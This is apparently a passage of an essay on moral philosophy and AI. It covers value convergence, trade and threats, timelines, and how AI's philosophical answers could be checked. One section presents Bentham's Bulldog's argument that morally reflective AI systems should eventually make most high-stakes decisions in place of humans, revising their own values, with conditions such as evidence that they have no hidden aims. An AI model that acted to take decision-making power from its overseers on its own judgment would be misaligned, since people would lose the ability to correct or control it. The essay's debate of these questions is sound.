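Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is a dilemma about moral realism. If there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks, the truth may well seem alien to most people. People might then learn it without caring, or avoid learning it because they don't want to be moved by it. If there are no such facts, different people's idealised values do not converge. Even two people who became classical utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best and what kind of brain or computer produces them most efficiently. Each might then think the other was wasting nearly everything.

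The second half of the dilemma depends on the claim that only a narrow range of possible futures would be very good. On an easygoing view, two people could disagree about the best experiences and still both be satisfied. The first half depends on a guess about how strange the moral truth would be. Some moral discoveries, such as that slavery is wrong, now seem obvious to almost everyone, but later generations would tend to find their values obvious whether or not they were correct.

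Moorhouse and MacAskill offer some weak evidence against the idea that great wealth might make people more altruistic because they would run out of things to buy for themselves. The world's billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would produce about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away roughly $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. Their giving would be a considerably larger share of what they spend, because they reinvest most of their income.

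### Trade between moral views

Most people may not need to converge on the right view. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful that a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, will find it, want to act on it and trade with everyone else. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a few want as much total wellbeing as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted.

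Trade is harder when several groups want all the resources, or when one group's ideal is terrible by another's standards. People who held the critical-level view from the earlier example would object to distant galaxies full of lives at level 10. They could still try to bargain. If the same resources could support 4 trillion people at level 20, the other side would lose only 20,000 of its 100,000 points, while the critical-level side would avoid a loss of 100,000. But the critical-level side would have to offer something worth those 20,000 points to the other side.

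People with similar views aren't necessarily good trading partners. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine two people who both value worship above everything but worship different gods. Each might have more to trade with an environmentalist than with the other.

The ability to bargain also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out such threats. If bads and goods weigh equally, the future loses two percentage points of its value. If bads weigh ten times as much, the top of the range that MacAskill favours, it loses eleven. If they weigh a hundred times as much, the future is worse than extinction. Threats are a serious gap in the case for trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that they haven't studied them closely, and that others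 hesitate to publish on them because discussion could make threats more likely.

Trade could also fail because too few people hold power, or because a majority bans something that only a minority values. MacAskill told Wiblin that he strongly favours spreading power widely. Any single ruler would probably have the wrong values, and would face too little disagreement to improve them. But the more widely humanity spreads power, the harder it will be to enforce a ban on settling space.

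MacAskill once thought that the future, if humanity survives, would have less than 1% of the value it could have. After working through these arguments, he raised his estimate to 5% to 10%. The new estimate is a judgement based on many uncertain considerations, not a calculation.

### Handing decisions to reflective AI

If people are unlikely to find the right values or act on them, one option is to let AI systems decide. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues that they should eventually make most high-stakes decisions. The pseudonymous writer, then a visiting scholar at Forethought, expects such systems to become wiser, more virtuous and much faster than people. On this view, the systems should change their priorities as they reflect on moral arguments, rather than preserve the values of the 21st century. They should act on moral facts if there are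 any, and otherwise follow a compromise among the views that people would hold after ideal reflection.

Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for handing most decisions over to AI systems. There should be strong evidence that the systems are aligned, meaning that they have no hidden aims of their own. They should be good at philosophy and willing to keep revising their values, but their preferences should otherwise be stable, which isn't true of current models. They should be intelligent enough for the decisions they will make and have already done well at less important tasks, such as running a company.

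Some of these conditions are hard to check. Bentham's Bulldog would ask professional philosophers whether the systems do philosophy better than the best humans, but also wants the systems to hold some moral views that people don't. Philosophers might not be able to tell new insights from errors. Governments could require the leading companies' models to agree on a plan, to stop any one company from imposing its values. But models trained on much the same data might share the same mistakes.

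People could instead stay in charge and take advice from AI. Bentham's Bulldog compares this to giving an amateur a veto over the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves, and expects people to ignore advice they dislike, such as to take wild animal suffering seriously. But people who would reject the advice have the same reason to refuse to hand over power. Bentham's Bulldog replies that people already accept that later generations will take over, even though their values will differ. The comparison with later generations is imperfect, because nobody can avoid being succeeded, and parents have some influence over how their children turn out.

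Handing over decisions to AI would also take power away from nearly everyone alive. Bentham's Bulldog answers this objection in several ways. Voters already delegate decisions to representatives, and democratic participation may matter only because it leads to better decisions. Humans could keep control of the solar system while AI decided what to do with the rest of space. Most future minds will probably be digital, so keeping power with humans could exclude far more beings than it protected. One way to hand over power would be to give digital minds political rights and let them become the majority.

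The last argument assumes that digital minds will be conscious and will have interests that votes would protect. *Better Futures* also lists digital minds multiplying until they control every election among its possible catastrophes. On views that give special importance to human values, the future might then lose almost everything worthwhile. Letting humans keep the solar system would reduce that loss, but only while the AI systems honoured the arrangement.

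Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a world run by a compromise among moral views would have less than 10% of the value of the best world, and that a world nobody deliberately guides would have less than 10% of the compromise's value. Suppose the best world is worth 100, the compromise 10, the unguided world 1, and a failed handover nothing. If a successful handover led only to the compromise, it would need more than a 10% chance of success to be better than the unguided world. But if humanity could expect a future worth 5 to 10 without the handover, as MacAskill estimates, the handover would need at least a 50% chance.

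## Whether ethics research can be left to future AI

If AI systems may one day be wise enough to make humanity's largest decisions, they should also be good at moral research, so perhaps people can leave it to them. Bostrom gave an early version of this argument in the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014). He pointed out that a discovery usually only brings forward an answer that somebody else would have found later. The benefit of having the answer sooner can be small even when the answer is important.

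Philosophers have argued about some moral questions for over two thousand years, so another decade or two may seem to matter little. Bostrom suggests leaving some of these questions to "our hopefully more competent successors" and first working to make sure that there are such successors. But he doesn't want everyone to stop thinking about values. According to *Superintelligence 29*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he gives high priority to the search for crucial considerations, ideas that could show, for instance, that a widely admired project does harm. Some of those ideas will be moral. His advice matters most for people who could switch to AI safety. An expert on family obligations who has nothing to contribute there loses little by carrying on.

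### How long the wait might be

A simple model captures the argument. Research now is worth its yearly benefit, b, times the number of years, T, until AI would do it better:

Value = b × T

A 90% reliable answer about hens would increase the value of the foundation head's grants by $2.34 million a year. If AI will have a better answer in two years, having this one now is worth $4.7 million, which is less than the $20 million the research programme would cost. If AI will take twenty years, having the answer now is worth $47 million, and the programme would be worth funding.

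That calculation assumes that the programme delivers its answer immediately. If the research takes d years, its value falls to b × (T − d), or to zero if AI finds the answer first.

| Years until AI does it better | Value if the answer is ready now | Value if the research takes three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.3 million | 0 |
| 2 | $4.7 million | 0 |
| 5 | $11.7 million | $4.7 million |
| 10 | $23.4 million | $16.4 million |
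| 20 | $46.8 million | $39.8 million |

The wait for AI that can do ethics research may be short. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If ethics is one of those tasks, an answer the foundation head already had when the post came out would have been worth at most about $2.7 million to her.

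These forecasts have changed quickly. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for a lesser milestone, the automation of software engineering at an AI company, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Less than three months before the November post, he was the most bullish of the group and still gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. An estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, changed their minds most. It was that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping. Under their own model, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. The forecasters could be surprised again, in either direction.

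T could also be longer for ethics for two other reasons. The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, though Lifland and colleagues urge the industry to pause. Their evidence also concerns AI research, where an experiment can quickly show whether an idea works, and doesn't measure progress in moral philosophy.

Because the benefit grows in proportion to T, the foundation head should use her average estimate of T and not the most likely one. Suppose she gives a 50% chance to one year, 30% to five years and 20% to twenty. The average is six years, so an answer available now is worth $14 million. A three-year project is worth $9.4 million, and 85% of that comes from the one-in-five chance that AI takes twenty years. Slow research is mostly a bet on slow AI. (All these figures are for one funder. If ten similar foundations would use the same answer, it is worth ten times as much,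 and even a two-year wait would justify the $20 million, provided that the answer came at once.)

Saving money to give later is also more attractive if the wait is short. With the earlier figures for investment growth and rising costs, waiting ten years for a free 90% reliable answer did less good than giving at once. If AI supplies that answer in two years, waiting yields about 117,000 QALYs, compared with 100,000 from giving at once.

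### What the model leaves out

In the model, a moral mistake causes a yearly loss that ends when AI supplies a better answer, but some losses will continue after that. Suppose the foundation head has to sign an irrevocable trust next year that commits $10 million a year for fifty years to either nets or hens. A 90% reliable answer before she signs would be worth $117 million across the fifty grants, ignoring discounting, but the same answer a day after signing would be worth nothing. It makes no difference to this decision whether AI arrives in two years or twenty, because she will already have signed.

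Companies that train AI systems face deadlines of this kind, because they have to give the systems some values and decide whose. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some people are sociopaths and sadists. They add that if some AI systems are moral patients, meaning beings whose interests matter in their own right, aligning them may violate their rights. Discovering this later would be too late for those systems. A podcast discussion from Forethought raises the further danger that people might select against moral conclusions that look weird to them and lock in something mediocre.

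Laws about digital minds could also be hard to undo, especially if those minds can vote, and so could claims on space. Forethought lists scarce orbital slots among the advantages of industrialising the solar system first, and the owner of a valuable slot would have strong reason to oppose a later theory of fair shares.

In an interview with the career advice group 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that people can leave many, but not all, of the challenges of rapid AI progress to aligned superintelligence. He expects technological progress to speed up much more than human decision-making. If the last century's technical progress had taken only a decade, about three months would have passed between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day. At that pace, people would have to make many new moral decisions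 before AI was good enough to advise them.

People might also be slow to take AI's advice. MacAskill expects governments to adopt AI more slowly than companies, because of worries about privacy, procurement and legitimacy. T should therefore run until people act on AI's answer, which may be well after AI has found it. If the foundation's board needed five extra years to trust AI on ethics but would accept human research at once, a two-year wait would become seven, and the human answer would be worth $16.4 million instead of $4.7 million. Boards may be slow to accept human research too, but an early start would at least let the debate begin sooner. It also helps if somebody on the board understands the reasons, because a board that switched to hens only on AI's advice would find it hard to defend the grant if a newspaper attacked it.

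Human work may also improve the answers that AI eventually gives. Clay and Ontiveros argue that philosophers have some obligation to help develop AI for philosophy as well as use it. In one plan in *Can AI do philosophy?*, by Bentham's Bulldog, human philosophers grade the first AI systems, which then grade their successors. The quality of the philosophers' judgement would therefore affect all the later systems.

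By the earlier rule, each percentage point of reliability on the question of hens is worth 1,360 QALYs, or $136,000, a year to the foundation. If human work raised AI's reliability from 90% to 91%, and the foundation kept using its answers for fifty years, the gain would be $6.8 million. That is more than the value of having a human answer two years early, and it doesn't include gains on other questions or to other users. But if AI learns a bias that philosophers share, one point of lost reliability would cost just as much.

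### Whether philosophy will fall behind

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety and metaphilosophy, thinks AI may speed up technology much more than philosophy. Metaphilosophy is the study of what philosophical questions are and how people can answer them.

Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, claims that a good long-term future requires right answers to many hard philosophical questions. He lists five ways people might get them: solving the problems themselves and programming the solutions into AI; coming to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and programming that in; having AI learn to do philosophy from humans; stopping technological progress and holding a long reflection before anyone settles space; or building AI that obeys its users, and hoping that enough users care about getting philosophy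 right. He expects that competition, poor coordination and human weaknesses would probably spoil each plan.

Dai expects philosophy to lag because nobody can easily tell when it has gone well. His *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares AI philosophy with the hands in AI pictures, which at the time often had four or six fingers. Good training examples were scarce in both cases. But developers could photograph more hands, and anyone can see that a hand has too many fingers, whereas good philosophy is hard to produce on demand and to recognise. Image generators have since become much better at hands, which fits his argument, because he had said that hands weren't ultimately a hard problem.

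Customers may also pay more for technical ability than for wisdom. Suppose AI makes technology advance ten times as fast as before and moral philosophy three times as fast. After a decade, technology would have advanced by the equivalent of a century at the old pace, and moral philosophy by thirty years. Despite the faster progress in philosophy, society would have seventy years' worth of new technology that philosophers hadn't prepared it for. This weakens the case for waiting, because AI would take longer to become good at ethics and new technology would bring the irreversible decisions forward.

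Dai's argument supports working on metaphilosophy and AI's philosophical competence before questions like how much hens matter. If AI systems will do most of the moral philosophy of the future, competent systems can correct today's mistakes, but incompetent ones may not preserve today's correct answers.

Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, raised two objections in the comments on the 2019 post. The first was that technology already advances faster than philosophy, so what matters is whether AI makes the gap grow faster than it would have otherwise. The second was that AI might narrow the gap. He reasoned that humans are only just capable of philosophy, and other animals can't do it at all, so philosophy may have more room for improvement than technology. He called these intuitions fragile and probably wrong. Dai replied that the obvious way to speed up philosophy with machine learning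 looked risky and that nobody had proposed a better one.

Shah also objected to Dai's argument that if people make little progress on metaphilosophy before human-level AI arrives, AI probably won't be able to help much with it. Shah answered that if the subject is too hard for AI, that is true whether or not people start now, and he saw no reason why AI would be unable to help merely because people hadn't started. This seems right about solving metaphilosophy. But people will have to judge whether AI's help is any good, which is a reason to start. They may need only enough metaphilosophy to supervise the work, and that is a much smaller task than finishing it.

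Another commenter asked how much philosophy people need to get right for a pretty good future rather than the best one. Dai conceded a significant chance that they don't need to get much right, but he didn't want to rely on that. On the fussy views described earlier, a pretty good future would still lose nearly all the value of the best one.

### A modest cost for a subjective century

Dai had discussed this earlier with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016). The post is about a way for AI to learn people's goals from their behaviour. Dai agreed with Armstrong that such a system would have to do moral philosophy well, and complained that few researchers acknowledged the difficulty.

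Christiano tentatively thought that the total direct losses from philosophical error would be "modest over the next subjective century". A subjective century presumably means a hundred years' worth of thinking, which would take two calendar years if AI thinks fifty times as fast as people do.

He was arguing against an older claim that people had to answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building AI, because they would have to fix the answers when they built it. If they don't have to fix the answers then, they can build AI that does as they ask, keep thinking with its help, and correct their mistakes later. He therefore wanted to treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems, and he was more confident of this than of his estimate of the cost. He also listed some questions on which poor philosophy could do harm sooner, including how to weigh speed against the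 risk of extinction and how to bargain effectively. He thought Dai overestimated the gap between technology and philosophy, but said he might become more enthusiastic about metaphilosophy if he changed his mind about this or about the cost.

Whether the loss is modest depends mainly on whether people can still correct the error afterwards. Suppose a moral mistake halves the value of the future for as long as it lasts, and the future lasts a billion years. If people correct it after a century, they lose one part in twenty million of the future's value. If there is a 1% chance that they can never correct it, the expected loss is 0.5%, about 100,000 times as much. (A century of error could still be terrible for whoever lives through it.) Christiano's estimate is reasonable for mistakes that people can undo, but Dai is worried about mistakes they can't undo, such as those of people who might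 lock in their current values to show loyalty to a religion or an ideology.

AI systems might do a century's worth of moral philosophy in two years, but the voters and legislators who have to approve their conclusions would have had only two years to think. This work helps if people are prepared to postpone irreversible decisions until they have caught up with it.

### Which questions can wait

A moral question is urgent if someone will make an irreversible decision that depends on it before AI can answer it well, and research could finish in time to affect that decision. By this test, the same subject can contain both urgent questions and questions that can wait.

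| Question | Can it wait for AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which theory of population ethics should guide the settlement of distant galaxies? | Yes | Delay loses little, as long as nobody claims or settles them first |
| What would the best possible life be like? | Yes | People can improve lives a great deal without knowing |
| How much extinction risk is worth accepting to get advanced AI sooner? | No | People have to decide before such AI exists |
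| How should AI systems' values stay open to revision? | No | Developers have to choose when they train the systems |
| How should people treat AI systems that may be moral patients? | Not entirely | People need a provisional answer before such systems become common |
| How can people tell a good moral argument from a merely persuasive one? | Not entirely | They need to know enough to judge AI's work |
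| How much do hens matter compared with people? | Depends on timing | Each year of error misdirects another year's grants |
| How much more does family count than strangers? | Depends on timing | People like Sophie can put off choosing a career for only so long |

Urgent decisions often don't require a full answer to the ethical questions behind them. How much risk to accept for the sake of faster AI depends partly on whether possible people count, which philosophers have disputed for decades. But even on the very generous assumption that advanced AI would prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, someone who cares only about the 8 billion people now alive should accept a year's delay if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations should accept it for a much smaller cut. Both should therefore support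 a delay that cuts the risk by one point, even if the dispute remains unsettled. They would disagree about a delay that cuts it by only 0.1 points, and in that case further work on population ethics could change the decision.

The same goes for the values of AI systems. In the discussion with Christiano, Vladimir Nesov suggested working out what kind of thing an AI's values are, in general enough terms that those values could later incorporate unexpected philosophical progress. Developers who managed that wouldn't need to know the right theory of wellbeing before training a model. They would still have to decide who may change its values and on what grounds, which is partly a moral question.

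For questions that depend on timing, the foundation head should prefer research that finishes quickly, and fund slow projects only up to what they would be worth if AI develops slowly. Sophie, who would have sacrificed as many as sixteen years of her career for an answer she could be certain of, shouldn't start a long course of study if she expects AI to give her that answer in two years. In the meantime, she could take work that keeps both careers open, though she also has to consider whether AI will leave either one available to her.

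Governments can allow more time for some urgent questions by postponing the decisions that depend on them. *Beyond Existential Risk* recommends a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, which would give everyone longer to work out how to divide them fairly. The ban would have to begin before anyone had a valuable claim to defend.

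## How well AI does philosophy and how its answers could be checked

Leaving moral questions to AI makes sense only if AI will answer them well and people can tell that it has. By late 2026 philosophers commonly used AI in their academic work, but they had few measurements of how well it did philosophy.

### What AI can do so far

*Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024) reported that philosophers didn't find language models useful, because the models had no memory or consistent beliefs and showed no curiosity. Noichl (2026) ran detection software on a sample of 11,954 papers published since 2021 and estimated, in *Around 12% of philosophy published today might be AI-generated*, that about 12% of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) notes that the figure depends on which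 detector one uses and how many false alarms one accepts.

In the summer of 2026, the journal *Philosophy & Public Affairs* knowingly published an article that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, had mostly written. In Goldstein's *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, the philosopher who submitted it says he supplied the thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected errors and approved the drafts, much as a heavy-handed supervisor might with a doctoral student. The article shows that Claude can write publishable philosophy under close expert direction, but it is much weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone. Its acceptance was also not an ordinary test, because *Philosophically speaking* (Linacre 2026) reports that the editor hoped to provoke questions about AI and scholarship. After a heated discussion, the journal banned AI-authored work, according to Daily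 Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*.

How fast AI is improving at philosophy is also unclear. Himmelreich and Meyer, who introduced the review-writing tool PhilLit in *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, pointed out that the length of software task the best model could complete, measured in an expert's time, rose from 56 minutes to about 6.5 hours in the year to February 2026. Nobody had a comparable figure for philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog judged in 2026 that models' answers to philosophical questions were better than most undergraduates' but not as good as doctoral students'. This is one writer's impression, and the gap between those two levels is wide.

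The most informative test measures whether models can judge philosophical arguments. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues collected 951 critiques, about half written by AI, of short argumentative texts and rated each critique by hand. They then asked 42 models to rate the critiques and measured how often each model put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, counting large mistakes more heavily. Random ratings produced an error of 0.173. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, had the lowest error, 0.080, while the much older GPT-3.5 had an error of 0.158.

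One of the texts is a supposed derivation of an "ought" from an "is". Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of her beliefs are true. A poor critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought", although that premise is only about what she believes. A good critique is that the second premise implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. Claude Opus 4 gave the poor critique 0.9 out of 1, while three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05.

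GPT-5 therefore made less than half the error of random ratings, but it was far from matching the experts. Style may also have helped it, since the AI-written critiques tended to be weak and the long human-written ones tended to be strong. The ranking measures agreement with a single rater, Cooper. *ArgBench* (2026), which covers 46 tasks, likewise found that models were worse at judging the quality of arguments than at finding, completing or writing them.

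Some benchmarks test how well models handle philosophical theories without requiring anyone to decide which theory is correct. For example, *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models understand theories of law and apply them in legal reasoning.

The models that Cooper and colleagues ranked are more than a year old, and current ones are much stronger. Better evidence may come from the *AI Philosophy Competition*, which invited essays written mainly by AI, each with a report on how the entrant produced it. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Christian Tarsney, and the results are due at the end of January. The winning essays will show the best that AI can do, but not how often it does that well, because entrants could guide the AI and choose which essays to submit.

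Experts may also change their standards as AI improves. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a three-year study in which 16 philosophers assessed anonymised answers to philosophical questions. As they got to know AI better, they increasingly recognised its formal competence but narrowed what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. The study is too small to show whether they unfairly shifted their standards or learned what formal competence leaves out.

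### Why moral answers are hard to check

Mathematics looks very different. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 337 results on open problems, following an earlier breakthrough on the Navier–Stokes problem. Weinberg (2026) reports in *Those OpenAI Math Results* that the average result took about three hours of computing. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz thought they were so badly written that nobody could read them without AI's help. But a mathematician can trust a proof she can hardly read if a program such as Lean has checked that every step follows from the axioms, whereas the foundation head has no such program to check the claim that hens matter.

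Cooper and colleagues call questions like hers conceptual, meaning that nobody has access to the true answer or an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress by debating arguments. Bentham's Bulldog points out that people seem to know many things they can't verify, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't begin five minutes ago with every appearance of age. He gives about 60% odds that the world could in principle build AI that discovers the right answers to important moral questions.

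The lack of a check also affects training. In the comments on Kaufman's August 2026 post *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers*, a mathematician who works in AI explained that developers have a model attempt a task several times, grade the attempts and reinforce the best one. Software can do the grading in mathematics and coding, but not in philosophy. This may be why extra reasoning before answering helped models so little in Cooper and colleagues' test. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112.

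Cooper and colleagues propose grading arguments instead of conclusions. Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarianism is true, but both sides can see that an objection about infinite amounts of happiness is irrelevant to someone who defends the theory only for a finite world. Grading arguments is a sensible way to train a better debating partner, but it doesn't measure r. A system could argue both sides of the question about hens superbly and still do no better than chance at picking the right one.

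### Starting with proofs

Ethics has some proofs, and AI could start with those. John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that if each person's preferences and society's ranking obey the axioms of expected utility theory, and society prefers whatever everyone prefers, then society must rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Gustaf Arrhenius has proved similar theorems about population ethics. AI could try thousands of combinations of axioms, and the proof assistant Lean could confirm which conclusions follow.

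The foundation head wondered whether a principle about pain implied that hens matter, and finding out was worth 25,400 QALYs to her. If she can state the principle precisely enough, a proof checker could answer that question with almost no risk of error.

But even with a proof, she still has to choose which axioms to keep, and Lean accepts any axioms. Lean also can't check whether a formal statement captures what she meant by "better" or "pain", which is another conceptual question. And since AI can prove endless correct but trivial theorems, somebody has to judge which ones matter.

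Clay and Ontiveros, who had urged fellow philosophers to help develop AI for philosophy, have built a working prototype called Pensatura that combines formal checks with ordinary argument. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) describes how the system records each argument's premises and an explicit claim about how they support the conclusion, so that either can be challenged later. It uses Lean for arguments it can formalise. The prototype deals with questions about AI research, such as how much authority a laboratory should give a system that helped design its own tests. Clay hopes it will eventually supply "philosophy on demand" to people making important decisions. He also asks philosophers to help work out what would count as success, so how to check the system's answers is still an open problem.

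### Letting AI grade AI

One way to train AI on questions without checkable answers is what Bentham's Bulldog calls an escalating ladder. Philosophers grade AI systems on how well they reason, regardless of whether the philosophers like the conclusions. Developers use the grades to improve the systems until they are somewhat better than most philosophers. Those systems then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on people being able to recognise better philosophy than they can produce. For example, most philosophers can see that Derek Parfit's work is very good, though few could have written it.

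That ability might run out near the top. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models' reviews of 300 machine-learning papers with those of human reviewers. All three models gave accepted papers higher ratings than rejected ones. But unlike the humans, none of them rated the papers chosen for talks above those chosen only for posters. The ladder needs graders who can tell good work from excellent work, and these models could only tell good from bad. (They were reviewing machine learning, so they might do better or worse at philosophy.)

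Graders may also mistake persuasion for insight. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice a philosopher gave in the New York Times column *The Ethicist*. GPT-4o's advice may have been better, but a system that had only learned what people like to hear would also get high ratings.

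Suppose the current system has an r of 0.70. In each round, graders choose between two possible successors, one two percentage points more reliable and the other two points less. If they choose the better one 80% of the time, r rises by an average of 1.2 points a round and reaches 0.76 after five rounds. If the worse one is more persuasive, and they choose correctly only 40% of the time, r falls to 0.68. The foundation head needs 0.728. The grades could rise in both cases, so she couldn't tell from them whether r was rising or falling.

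Human graders may not provide an independent check either. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that some journal referees already use AI to write their reports. Bentham's Bulldog raises the deeper problem that the ideal Kantian might reason exactly as well as the ideal utilitarian, in which case grading for skill would not show which of them was right.

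### Borrowing methods that work elsewhere

As Bentham's Bulldog presents it, Carl Shulman's plan is for developers to build several superintelligent systems that reason in different ways. One might put more weight on intuitions, for instance, and another on simplicity. The developers would test all of them on mathematics, science and forecasting, where answers can be checked, then put the moral questions to whichever system did best.

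This guards against mere persuasiveness, because a persuasive argument doesn't make a forecast correct. But the best way to reason about physics may be a poor way to reason about ethics. A physicist is right to drop an intuition that conflicts with a simple, successful theory, whereas in ethics the intuition that pointless agony is bad may be part of the evidence that any theory has to fit. A system that started out certain that only humans matter could reason without error and still never learn that hens matter too, because its views would be consistent with each other.

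The foundation head might think there is a 60% chance that skill at checkable questions carries over to ethics, and expect the winning system to be 90% reliable about hens if it does and 50% reliable if it doesn't. Its average reliability would then be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, barely above her threshold, so its answer would be worth only about 1,600 QALYs. If she could first find out whether the skill carries over, she would ignore the answer when it doesn't, and the value would rise to 0.6 × 23,400, or about 14,000 QALYs. Being able to check the system would therefore add about 12,400 QALYs, far more than its answer is worth unchecked.

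It's hard to see how she would find out. She could test the system on moral questions that people now consider settled, such as slavery, but the answers appear throughout its training data. A system trained only on texts from before 1700 would be a fairer test, although she would still be assuming that people today are right.

### Agreement between systems

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests trusting AI where differently built systems converge. Sources that are too weak to be useful alone can be useful together. A single source with an r of 0.7 was worthless to the foundation head, but if three such systems make independent errors and all favour hens, her credence rises from 1% to 11.4%, and she should switch. If only two favoured hens, she would stay with nets. This rule gains her an average of 0.01 × 0.343 × 3.7 million − 0.99 × 0.027 × 100,000, or about 10,000 QALYs.

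AI systems are unlikely to be that independent, because developers train them on much the same books and websites, and increasingly on one another's output. Suppose there is some chance that this shared training data makes all three give the same answer, which is still right only 70% of the time.

| Chance that a shared background decides all three answers | Value of consulting them (QALYs) |
|---|---|
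| 0 | 10,000 |
| 25% | 6,600 |
| 50% | 3,100 |
| 72.5% or more | 0 |

Adding a fourth or a tenth system from the same sources would help very little. Agreement would be stronger evidence if the systems reasoned in different ways, or if one was trained by the ladder and another was chosen by Shulman's method. But all of them would still learn from human writing about ethics, nearly all of which is by people who ate animals or lived among people who did.

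### Philosophy as a human would do it

Carlsmith instead aims for AI that does human-like philosophy. He treats philosophy as part of how a mind extends its concepts to new kinds of cases. For example, an AI system trained to be honest will be able to predict and influence people far better than any human could. It can't learn from examples of ordinary lying where honest argument ends and manipulation begins, so it will have to work out how honesty applies to its new powers. Carlsmith wants it to do this the way people would, and he distinguishes the ability to reason like that from the disposition to do so unprompted.

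It is easier to check whether an AI's philosophical judgements are human-like than whether they are correct, because people can compare its judgements about new cases with their own, at least for cases they can understand. But the system may inherit human mistakes, and even a perfect imitator would be no more reliable than the philosophers it copied. One reader objected that training AI on examples of human philosophy might leave it stuck on the same disputes as philosophers today.

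How much this matters depends on what moral information is about. If there are moral facts that hold regardless of what anyone thinks, human-like reasoning is useful only insofar as it leads to true beliefs about them. If the right values for people are the ones they would hold after careful reflection, the system should reason as they would, and a cleverer method that reached different values would be a mistake.

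### Whether people want philosophy automated

The best-developed case for using AI in philosophy is for tools that help philosophers rather than replace them. Clay and Ontiveros note that philosophy would be far worse off if every book, article and notebook vanished, and they think AI could help it about as much as writing has. They describe six kinds of tools, for recommending reading, summarising a literature, mapping how positions relate, simulating an opponent, translating arguments into formal logic and reasoning through large sets of claims. Philosophers with such tools would find more objections, errors and alternatives, and so would probably end up with more true beliefs.

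The last step is doubtful because a tool that finds every objection to a theory will also find every reply. AI Impacts' *The purpose of philosophical AI will be* makes the more modest claim that foreseeable language models will help people navigate existing philosophy but won't produce interesting new philosophy by themselves.

Kaufman rejects the idea that philosophy should accumulate truths. Like Dietrich, he doesn't think it ever settles its big disputes. He thinks philosophy resembles literature and that it therefore matters who wrote it. Chiodo (2026), in *What AI philosophers lack*, similarly holds that AI philosophy can't replace human philosophy, and Spiegel (2026) asks in the title of a paper on automating philosophy whether people should want to automate it.

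Some replies to Kaufman were strong. One commenter said that philosophy only seems to make no progress because questions stop counting as philosophy once people can answer them, as happened with whether matter consists of atoms. Another thought that even if philosophers never agree on a theory of mind, they learn which arguments for each theory fail, and that AI should be very good at working this out. But somebody who accepts that philosophy aims at truth can still want to do it herself. As another commenter put it, working out why something is wrong may change how a person treats others in a way that reading the answer may not.

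The foundation head wants to give her money to the right cause. If an AI system could reliably tell her which one that is, it would be odd to refuse the answer because nobody had worked hard to reach it. Someone working out her own values to decide how to live may be in a different position. If reflection partly creates those values, there may be no existing answer for AI to find.

Making philosophy easier to produce also makes it harder to know what to read. Weinberg's *New* (2026) announces a series on the philosophy of AI and quotes the series editor, Seth Lazar, as observing that AI can now produce a superficially plausible philosophy paper in a single attempt. Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026) argues that an expert's choice to put a view in her own words is itself evidence that the view deserves attention. A reply pointed out that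 journals have no reliable public way to verify who wrote a paper, so a rule requiring human authorship would depend largely on honesty.

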